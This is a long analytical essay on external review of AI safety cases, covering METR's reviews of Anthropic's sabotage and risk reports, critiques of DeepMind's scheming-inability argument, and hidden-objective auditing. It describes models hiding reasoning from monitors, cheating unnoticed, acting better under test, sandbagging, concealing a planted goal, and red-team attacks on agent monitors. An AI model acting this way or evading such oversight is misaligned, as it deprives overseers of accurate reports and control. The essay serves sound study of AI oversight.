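These failure rates do not apply to safety designs in general. Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different lessons and did not claim that the sample was representative. The 2018 figure is more informative because Athalye and colleagues set out to cover one kind of defence at a single conference. Two of the nine defences survived, and the study excluded defences with mathematical guarantees, which should be harder to break.

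Researchers also have more reason to write up a successful attack than a failed one. The proposals in this section are famous partly because someone found an interesting flaw in them.

The record also understates how well authors check their own work, because they rarely publish the flaws they catch in their drafts. If an author catches nine flaws out of ten, readers will see only the tenth. Almost every flaw in a published design is one that its authors missed or chose to leave in, however good they are at checking.

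Unusually, Barnes and Christiano published a list of flaws that their own team found and fixed. The list has at least seven entries, including the evasive answers and the shifting meanings. They also described the one flaw they could not fix, the obfuscated arguments problem. If they had published only the final rules for debate and an outsider had then discovered that problem, their work would have looked like another case of authors failing to see a flaw in their own design.

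## What outside reviewers found in AI companies' safety cases

METR, the nonprofit Barnes founded, has published a similar record of Anthropic's repairs to its safety cases. In three reviews, METR counted the objections that Anthropic resolved after seeing a draft, so readers can see some flaws that would normally be fixed before publication.

Anthropic calls these documents risk reports because they estimate how much risk exists rather than argue that it falls below a level set in advance, but they are otherwise safety cases. METR grades its objections to them by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant issue makes some claim meaningfully less certain, and a critical issue would probably affect the main conclusion. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reports.

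### The pilot sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, meaning actions an AI takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and judged the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. It supported this judgment with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

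According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the review process lasted from 20 August to 26 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour, and its evidence that Opus 4 had not reached a threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. To check Anthropic's answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

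Part of the checklist concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this text for signs of bad intentions. If they also reward or penalise the model for what it writes there, it may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and misbehave anyway. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

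This is the clearest example in these reviews of a flaw the author didn't know about. METR helped uncover it by working out which fact the argument depended on, and by asking again after getting a reassuring answer. Anthropic did the searching, so METR's contribution was not a more skilful reading of the evidence.

The discovery weakened Anthropic's claim about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that a model with bad motives would need a strategy for hiding them, and would have to devise it without writing any of it down. METR replied that hiding might not take a strategy. Anthropic had penalised the cheating it caught during training, so the model could have picked up a habit of cheating where nobody noticed and not mentioning it. Anthropic countered that mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code, and that it expected the mentions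 to fall faster if the model were learning to hide. METR did not think it was obvious what the rates would be, whether or not the model was learning to hide.

METR still considered such hidden misbehaviour unlikely in Opus 4 and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were dropped. Anthropic revised its report in response to many of the dropped issues but settled others in conversation, some of which may have been false alarms.

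Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which had not written the report, also reviewed it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) write in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that both reviews endorsed their assessment of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. They largely agreed with the reviewers. They say that drafting the report and working with both teams led to substantial changes in their account of how sabotage could happen, and to changes in training meant to keep the models' written reasoning honest and easy to monitor.

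An internal team therefore reached the same verdict as the outside reviewers, and Bowman and colleagues do not say which team prompted which change. The two reviews were not independent either, because METR had read a draft of the internal one and could build on its doubts or be steered by them. As a result, the overlap between their findings would be a poor guide to how many flaws both missed.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

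Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026. This time METR had three weeks to review it, from 11 February to 4 March. METR saw the unredacted report and another draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* again found that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR had two main disagreements with the reasoning. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. METR wanted Anthropic to measure how often Opus 4.6 recognised tests and how much this changed its behaviour. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested it might have missed other kinds. In METR's measurements, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor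 in five, although METR had not checked the two models in the same way.

The other disagreement was about the limits of the model's abilities. Anthropic's main evidence for those limits was a small staff survey, and METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability.

METR was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from the tests, but it accepted the overall conclusion. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

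The pilot report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, because another developer might have weaker safeguards. METR also noticed that the new report left out this condition, though it still discussed sabotage inside other companies. People who had reviewed the earlier report were well placed to spot the omission.

METR's first version of this review lists eight significant issues. After Anthropic revised its report, METR dropped two of them, along with six minor ones. One of the two was that Anthropic had looked for the origin of bad goals mainly in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, though earlier stages could produce them too. The other was that Anthropic had not said clearly which abilities a model would need for sabotage. The objections about artificial tests and weak evidence on abilities remained. Anthropic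 sent its revised report six days after receiving METR's draft, enough time to clarify an argument but probably not to run new experiments.

### The survey behind the automated-research argument

The staff survey mattered even more in Anthropic's general risk report of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The worry is that an AI able to do research without people could speed up the development of more powerful AI or weapons. Opus 4.6 scored so well on most of Anthropic's tests for this ability that they could no longer show what it was unable to do, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

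METR reviewed the section between 6 March and 27 April, with access to the survey questions and to summaries of some internal monitoring. It objected to several steps of the argument.

| Step in Anthropic's argument | METR's main objection |
|---|---|
| Staff did not think Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, so it cannot fully automate AI research | The survey could not show that the chance was low |
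| If it cannot automate AI research, it cannot automate other dangerous research | Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would come first |
| If it cannot fully automate research, the risk is very low | AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it |

METR rated all three objections significant. In a hypothetical example of the last one, a team spends 90% of its time running experiments. If AI makes that part almost instant, the team can work nearly ten times as fast while people still choose every research question.

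The first problem with the survey was that its answer options were too coarse. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as one who put it at 45%. Sixteen such answers therefore can't distinguish a staff who all believe 1% from a staff who all believe 45%.

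METR treated the coarse answer options as a significant issue and the small sample as a minor one, because asking a thousand people would not have made the answers more precise. It suggested adding an option such as "Very unlikely" for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Even with better options, the answers might not have been accurate. METR doubted that people can judge how AI affects their own work because of its 2025 trial, in which experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower.

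Five of the 16 employees at first chose an answer above the lowest one. Three said a replacement within three months was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It wrote that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

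Some of the five may well have misread the question. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it could correct misreadings that made a model look dangerous but not ones that made it look safe. An employee may also find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. It rated the issue minor.

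The survey's wording could also have influenced employees' answers. Employees could see from the first line that Anthropic would use the survey to rule a stricter safety level in or out, and the crucial question was in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR called this a significant issue with how Anthropic presented its evidence. In fact, 15 people put the chance below 50%, some only after a follow-up, and one did not say.

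METR had missed this itself a few weeks earlier. In its March review of the sabotage report, METR criticised the same survey and follow-ups but repeated Anthropic's statement that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones. METR found the error only when it examined the survey more closely for a report that depended on it.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscount and to add the word "modest", which Anthropic had left out when describing the improvements in the question. Those two corrections reduced the issues in the review from five significant and four minor to four significant and three minor. They made the description of the survey accurate but did not make the survey a better measure of risk.

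METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion, although it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, because it had other evidence. It had evaluated Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been in public use for months without credible reports that it was automating any dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the original report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

Evidence from the months of public use came too late to inform the decision to release the model. No one has reported any resulting harm from Opus 4.6. But if a model could automate dangerous research, a company that waited for such evidence would learn this only after the release had caused harm.

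### An early-warning threshold

In November 2026 METR returned to the same subject in Anthropic's August report, with much better access. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive internal data, which METR was using for a wider study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, published as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

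METR concluded that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had posed little catastrophic risk, but it also thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgments are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. Still, the disagreement goes further than the one in the spring, when METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but faulted the evidence for it. This time, METR questioned how close the models were to being dangerous.

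Even with more access, METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Outside readers can't easily judge the evidence for themselves because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Other parts of the August report got a lighter check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Saying just that METR reviewed the August report would obscure how different the two reviews were.

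### DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme

Reviewers can also examine a safety case in detail using only what a company publishes. In 2025 Google DeepMind published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people reviewed that argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had backgrounds in safety engineering, AI governance and machine learning, and some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and was able to comment on a draft near the end.

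The team used a method that divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement the author wants the reader to accept, for example that the model lacks some ability. Evidence might be test results. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, or why several smaller claims together support a larger one. Reviewers then look at every point for defeaters, which can challenge a claim directly with a counterexample or challenge the reason for believing it.

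DeepMind's argument has a simple logical form. Let $H$ mean that the model could cause severe harm, $S$ that it has the stealth of a top human, and $A$ that it has basic situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is working in. Then:

$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A) \qquad\qquad \neg S \vee \neg A \qquad\qquad \therefore\ \neg H$$

DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that its model lacks at least one of them and so cannot cause such harm. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so a critic has to dispute one of them. DeepMind supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. It supported the first mostly by analogy with its own employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company,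 so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital as counterexamples

A single case of severe harm without exceptional stealth would refute the first premise, and Barrett and colleagues offered two main ones. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. In both cases the people involved had access to a powerful system and the usual checks failed, though nobody was hiding anything.

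DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital is one of the weaker examples because its loss was less than half the $1 billion threshold.

Both were also accidents. Colleagues may approve an honest mistake because its author sincerely believes it is fine, whereas a saboteur has to hide an intention. Barrett and colleagues understood from DeepMind that its main claim covered more than deliberate harm: oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike failure is a direct counterexample to that claim. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim about scheming, though it suggests that a saboteur could do great damage with a change that looks like an ordinary mistake.

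The reviewers only briefly mention a third case, the French bank Société Générale, although it fits the narrower claim better. In 2008 the bank lost €4.9 billion after a junior trader, Jérôme Kerviel, hid enormous unauthorised trades from his managers. Defending DeepMind's premise would require arguing that Kerviel was one of the stealthiest people in the world.

The first premise is also weak because an AI may not need situational awareness if its instructions, its tools or a leaked password give it the information it would otherwise have to work out. It also may not need stealth if it can persuade people to relax their oversight. Because either ability might be enough by itself, DeepMind has to show that the model lacks both, and the reviewers recommended that it rewrite the argument this way.

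### How much the tests could show

The second premise depended on test results, which Barrett and colleagues weighed by asking how much more likely each result would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

A ratio near 1 means the result is little evidence for or against the claim. In most of the awareness tests, the model had to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file. A model with no awareness would fail, but so might an aware model that handled files badly or gave up early. The failures were therefore moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do this, but weak evidence that it lacked situational awareness. The reviewers reported these judgements in words because numbers would have been too subjective.

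The reviewers also counted the eleven awareness tests as only about three distinct tests, because nine of them used the configuration-file pattern. They thought two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim and two were weak evidence against it. In one of the latter two, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without the people noticing.

The team grouped objections like these into three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original safety case does not establish its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that the system is dangerous. One criticised the safety case's reliance on tests, another its reliance on human oversight, and the third its lack of evidence about how DeepMind manages safety as an organisation, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing.

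Barrett and colleagues applied a very high standard in places. They noted that safety engineers typically want the chance of a catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure. No current AI model would meet that standard, and they acknowledged that the gaps they found reflect the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

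The reviewers judged the safety case as support for a deployment decision, which was a fair standard only if that was its purpose. DeepMind cited it in the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the reviewers could not tell whether it had influenced the decision to deploy the model or was only a research exercise. If it was research, the missing list of hazards and the undefined level of harm matter much less than the counterexamples.

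### What DeepMind already knew

Barrett and colleagues list 20 defeaters and mark the 10 that DeepMind had already raised. DeepMind had written that an AI might act too fast for its overseers, have more chances to do harm than a person, or be so good at something like hacking that it needed little stealth. It had also said that economic pressure might weaken oversight, that the human scores it used for comparison were few and noisy, and that the model might have deliberately done badly on the tests.

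The other ten include the overly broad main claim, the possibility that one ability is enough, the lack of evidence for effective oversight and the narrowness of the awareness tests. At least one of the ten was not entirely new, since DeepMind had itself called its thresholds "somewhat arbitrary" before the reviewers objected that it had set a pass mark arbitrarily.

DeepMind's authors found about half of the listed problems without help, which is more than the theory that authors avoid seeing flaws in their own work would predict. But they concluded that the safety case would hold for the near future without explaining why these problems did not undermine it. Barrett and colleagues objected that an author who leaves a doubt unresolved should estimate the remaining risk and justify accepting it. An outside reviewer can therefore be useful even when the author already knows about a problem,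 by pointing out that the author has acknowledged it without addressing it.

Much of the benefit also seems to have come early. Before the structured analysis, each team member read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. Together, these notes already contained many of the concerns that the team later developed in detail, and members with more experience of AI and safety engineering found more of them. The later analysis left out a few points from the first reading, such as the assumption that a model either can or can't scheme, with nothing in between. A company that could not wait three months might get a good share of the findings by having several experts read its safety case separately for a few days.

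Outside reviews need to be quick because a safety case applies only for a limited time. DeepMind published its safety case in May 2025 and expected it to cover immediate successors of the model within four months. The review is dated April 2026, eleven months later. Barrett and colleagues do not report any answer from DeepMind to particular objections, or any decision that changed because of the review.

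### Which findings were new, and which made a difference

| Finding | Did the author already know? | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning may not have been negligible | No; Anthropic found out when METR asked for details | Anthropic revised the report |
| One survey response was missing, not negative | Anthropic had the response but described it wrongly | METR expected a correction |
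| The survey's lowest answer covered any chance below 50% | Anthropic wrote the options but may not have seen the problem | METR relied on other evidence |
| Ordinary failures can cause severe harm without stealth | DeepMind's argument did not address it | No reported change |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro might have underperformed on purpose | Yes; DeepMind listed it | No reported change |

Reviewers did not persuade a company in any of these cases that its model was more dangerous than it had said. The companies may have been right, as the uneventful public use of Opus 4.6 suggests. But reviewers can also find serious flaws in the argument for a verdict such as "very low" risk and still accept the verdict, particularly when they may use evidence from after the release. These were also easy cases, because the models' limited abilities made up for gaps in the reasoning. Nobody yet knows how well the same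 reviewers would judge a plausible safety case for a dangerous model.

The findings also required different levels of access. Anyone who had DeepMind's paper and knew something about software disasters could have thought of CrowdStrike, but outsiders could learn about the missing survey response and the training pressure only if Anthropic chose to answer questions.

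## Whether reviewers see enough and whether companies act on what they find

An ordinary review can't show what the reviewers would have found with more access, because nobody has a full list of the flaws. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by planting a flaw in a language model and having four teams look for it.

The flaw was an unwanted goal. AI developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of a human judge. Marks and colleagues gave their model documents describing 52 invented errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. After they trained it to exploit most of these errors, it exploited the rest too, which suggested that it had learned a general goal of getting high scores from reward models. They then trained it not to admit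 this when asked.

Three of the teams could study the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the goal. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and it failed to identify the goal.

One failure by one team is weak evidence. The experiment also favoured the other three teams, because the training data contained documents that explicitly described the errors, and a goal that a model picked up by accident would not be documented this way. In follow-up work, the researchers, who already knew the goal, got the model to reveal it by having it write the user's side of a conversation. This method doesn't require access to the model's internals, so the fourth team may have failed as much because it didn't think of the method as because it lacked data.

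The timing of reviewers' access also matters. Until recently, outsiders often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. Tests of the final version also reveal little about a company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers everything its staff do with a model.

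### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to show readers how far a favourable verdict depends on trusting the company. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, while at AAL-4 auditing would be continuous. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal.

Some invented numbers show why the level matters. Suppose an honest company always passes its audit. If the auditor mostly reads the company's own records, a company that falsified them might pass 90% of the time, so a pass lowers the odds of falsification by only 10%. If the auditor has independent sources and would pass such a company 5% of the time, a pass lowers the odds by 95%. A company could advertise either result as a clean audit.

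### The agreements of late 2026

A METR team has worked inside Anthropic since October 2026, with nearly the same access to tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors. The team has six members and works on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced narrower agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the internal workings of models). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give further details.

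| Reviewer | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and from how it develops them | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic can't veto a report but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
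| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Subject to redaction of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
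| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Researchers work inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own tools | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of that pledge, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

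Dividing the work by subject lets each of OpenAI's reviewers go deeper, but they can miss a flaw that spans several subjects, as Boeing's engineering teams missed the combination of MCAS and several alarms. OpenAI's first assessments also focus on training and internal use, which leaves out most of what customers might do with a model.

The most serious limit on Transluce is that it can't publish its results on internal models. It will test at least one model that OpenAI has not released, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that such models can do damage outside the company. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority would hear about a problem, but nobody outside OpenAI's own structure would.

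Apollo Research agreed not to publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from reports based on misremembered conversations. But OpenAI has the least reason to confirm the most damaging remarks, which may also be the hardest for Apollo to verify independently.

Both reviewers can at least report what OpenAI refused. Apollo can say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce can ask for more access during the project and will publish a list of its requests and which ones OpenAI turned down. This gives OpenAI more reason not to refuse a request, but only if the reviewer knows what to ask for.

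OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. A cryptographer usually loses little by waiting a few weeks to publish an attack, because the cipher stays the same. But AI companies replace their models every few months, so after a long delay, an assessment could describe a model that is no longer in use.

### What readers of METR's assessment could not see

METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows how redaction can limit an outside review. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, Lorica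 notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Readers can see some of the evidence. Scores on Anthropic's combined benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

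At the bottom of that range, Anthropic has barely sped up, and at the top, it makes nearly three years of progress in one. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which together made up most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can't redo the analysis with that evidence weighted differently, and other experts can't check it for mistakes, so the public has no outside review of METR's judgement.

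Careful wording can also withhold information without a redaction. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its estimate, but it would have been equally consistent with 1.2, so only someone who had seen the private version could point out how close the estimate was to two.

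Partway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the decision doesn't show that Anthropic was hiding a bad result. The public knows about the dropped check only because METR disclosed it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

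Another disclosure resembled Bak-Coleman's invented example of a job offer to an evaluator. One member of the METR team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### The case for secrecy

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. It said its redactions to the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

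There could be a real safety reason for the redactions. If Anthropic has found ways to make AI research much faster, publishing them would help its competitors go faster too, and everyone would have less time to find flaws. But a company that cared only about profit would redact the same passages, so readers can't tell the motive from the redactions alone.

The argument is stronger for security weaknesses. In March 2026 a METR employee finished three weeks of trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company. This work produced a 26-page report for Anthropic, and METR (2026) shared even a redacted version with only some of its own staff. A public list of the weaknesses could help a person misuse those agents, or help the agents themselves, which may read it in their training data or on the web.

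Ciphers that follow Kerckhoffs's rule stay secure even when their design is public, but many AI monitors probably work partly because the model doesn't know what they miss. Until developers can build monitors that stay effective after publication, reviewers will have good reasons to keep some findings private, at least until the company fixes the flaws. In May, METR published more detailed results from the exercise.

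But these reasons mostly apply to details, and rarely justify hiding a reviewer's overall conclusion or the fact that the company removed something. For the November assessment, METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts could go into the public report. A regulator or a second group of outside experts could also read the unredacted versions and check the first reviewer's reasoning without giving the details to competitors or attackers.

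### What happened to 1,120 findings

Giving reviewers full access achieves little if the company ignores their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to measure how companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then searched the public record for responses.

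| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of those 179, findings with no specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86%) |

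A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) received such a response.

A company could fix a flaw and still fail the test by not mentioning who found it. If companies fixed a share $r$ of the flaws, and publicly credited the reviewer for a share $d$ of those fixes, then

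$$r \times d \approx 0.14$$

If companies credited reviewers for half of their fixes, they fixed about 28% of the flaws. If they credited reviewers for one fix in five, they fixed about 70%. The study can't distinguish between these cases, and Casper and colleagues limit their conclusion to public evidence.

Companies may keep quiet about a fix for several reasons. They may have known about the flaw already, or not want to draw attention to older versions that still have it. A lawyer may have advised them not to admit a problem. They may also have replaced the model for other reasons, or decided that the reviewer was wrong. Some useful responses, such as correcting a report, would not count as mitigations even if a company announced them. For example, Anthropic revised its sabotage reports after METR's reviews, which made their arguments more accurate.

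On the other hand, companies like to publicise safety improvements, so silence is still some evidence that they haven't made any. And a customer deciding whether to rely on a model can't take account of an unannounced fix.

Governments also did little with the findings. Casper and colleagues documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

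### Flaws that companies fixed

Some fixes are well documented. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two weaknesses that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, which uses a computer on a person's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another kind of attack could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

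The METR employee who tested Anthropic's monitoring found several new vulnerabilities, and METR reports that some have since been patched. Later in 2026, a METR employee and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's equivalent system and also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. In 2025, METR recommended changes to OpenAI's safety experiments for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of those recommendations and how OpenAI followed up on them.

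Most of these were security holes, which are the easiest kind of finding to act on. An engineer can reproduce the attack, write a patch and run the attack again, and the company can keep selling the product. There is no such patch when reviewers find that a model may behave better in tests than in real use, or that the evidence for a safety claim is weak. The right response might be to delay a release or spend months on new experiments, and the documented fixes are little evidence of whether companies would do that.

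Reviewers also don't always get to check the fixes. METR (2026) states that its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in didn't cover OpenAI's own investigation or planned fixes. Readers can use the report to understand how the agents behaved, but not to judge whether OpenAI's response was adequate.

In aviation, the FAA must answer the NTSB's recommendations, which is a remedy for unexplained silence. Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommend formal mechanisms for companies to respond to findings and for someone to verify the repairs. A duty to reply would not make a company fix anything, but it would show which of the 154 findings the company had fixed, disputed or ignored.

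### Whether weak review is worse than none

A weak check can do harm if people mistake it for a strong one. Gyges argued that calling METR a meaningful check on Anthropic is so implausible that it "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". If legislators believe somebody is already supervising AI companies, they may see less need for a supervisor that companies can't dismiss. Gyges also pointed out that the best-known self-regulated industries sell entertainment, such as films and video games, and that companies in those industries don't regularly say their products threaten human survival.

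The pollution audits in Gujarat show that false assurance is dangerous, because a regulator who trusted the auditors' reports would have had little reason to visit the plants. METR, by contrast, publishes its disagreements, its conflicts of interest and the limits of its access. A careful reader of its November assessment would be more worried about Anthropic's transparency afterward, but someone who heard only that METR had reviewed it would not.

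It is harder to tell whether voluntary review has made legislation less likely. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026, after METR had published several reviews of Anthropic's reports, so voluntary review did not prevent legislation there. Legislators elsewhere might still have acted sooner without it. The false-assurance objection is stronger as a criticism of how companies describe these arrangements than as a reason to stop them, since without METR the public would not have learned about the figure of 1.97 or the dropped check.

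Voluntary review also leaves the burden of proof with the public. Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI company can release its product without first satisfying a regulator. Outsiders then have to show that something is wrong with the model, using access the company grants and evidence it may redact. Nobody outside the company can reject a safety case, even though one seems to shift the burden back to the developer. METR judged part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report inadequate, and the model stayed on sale.

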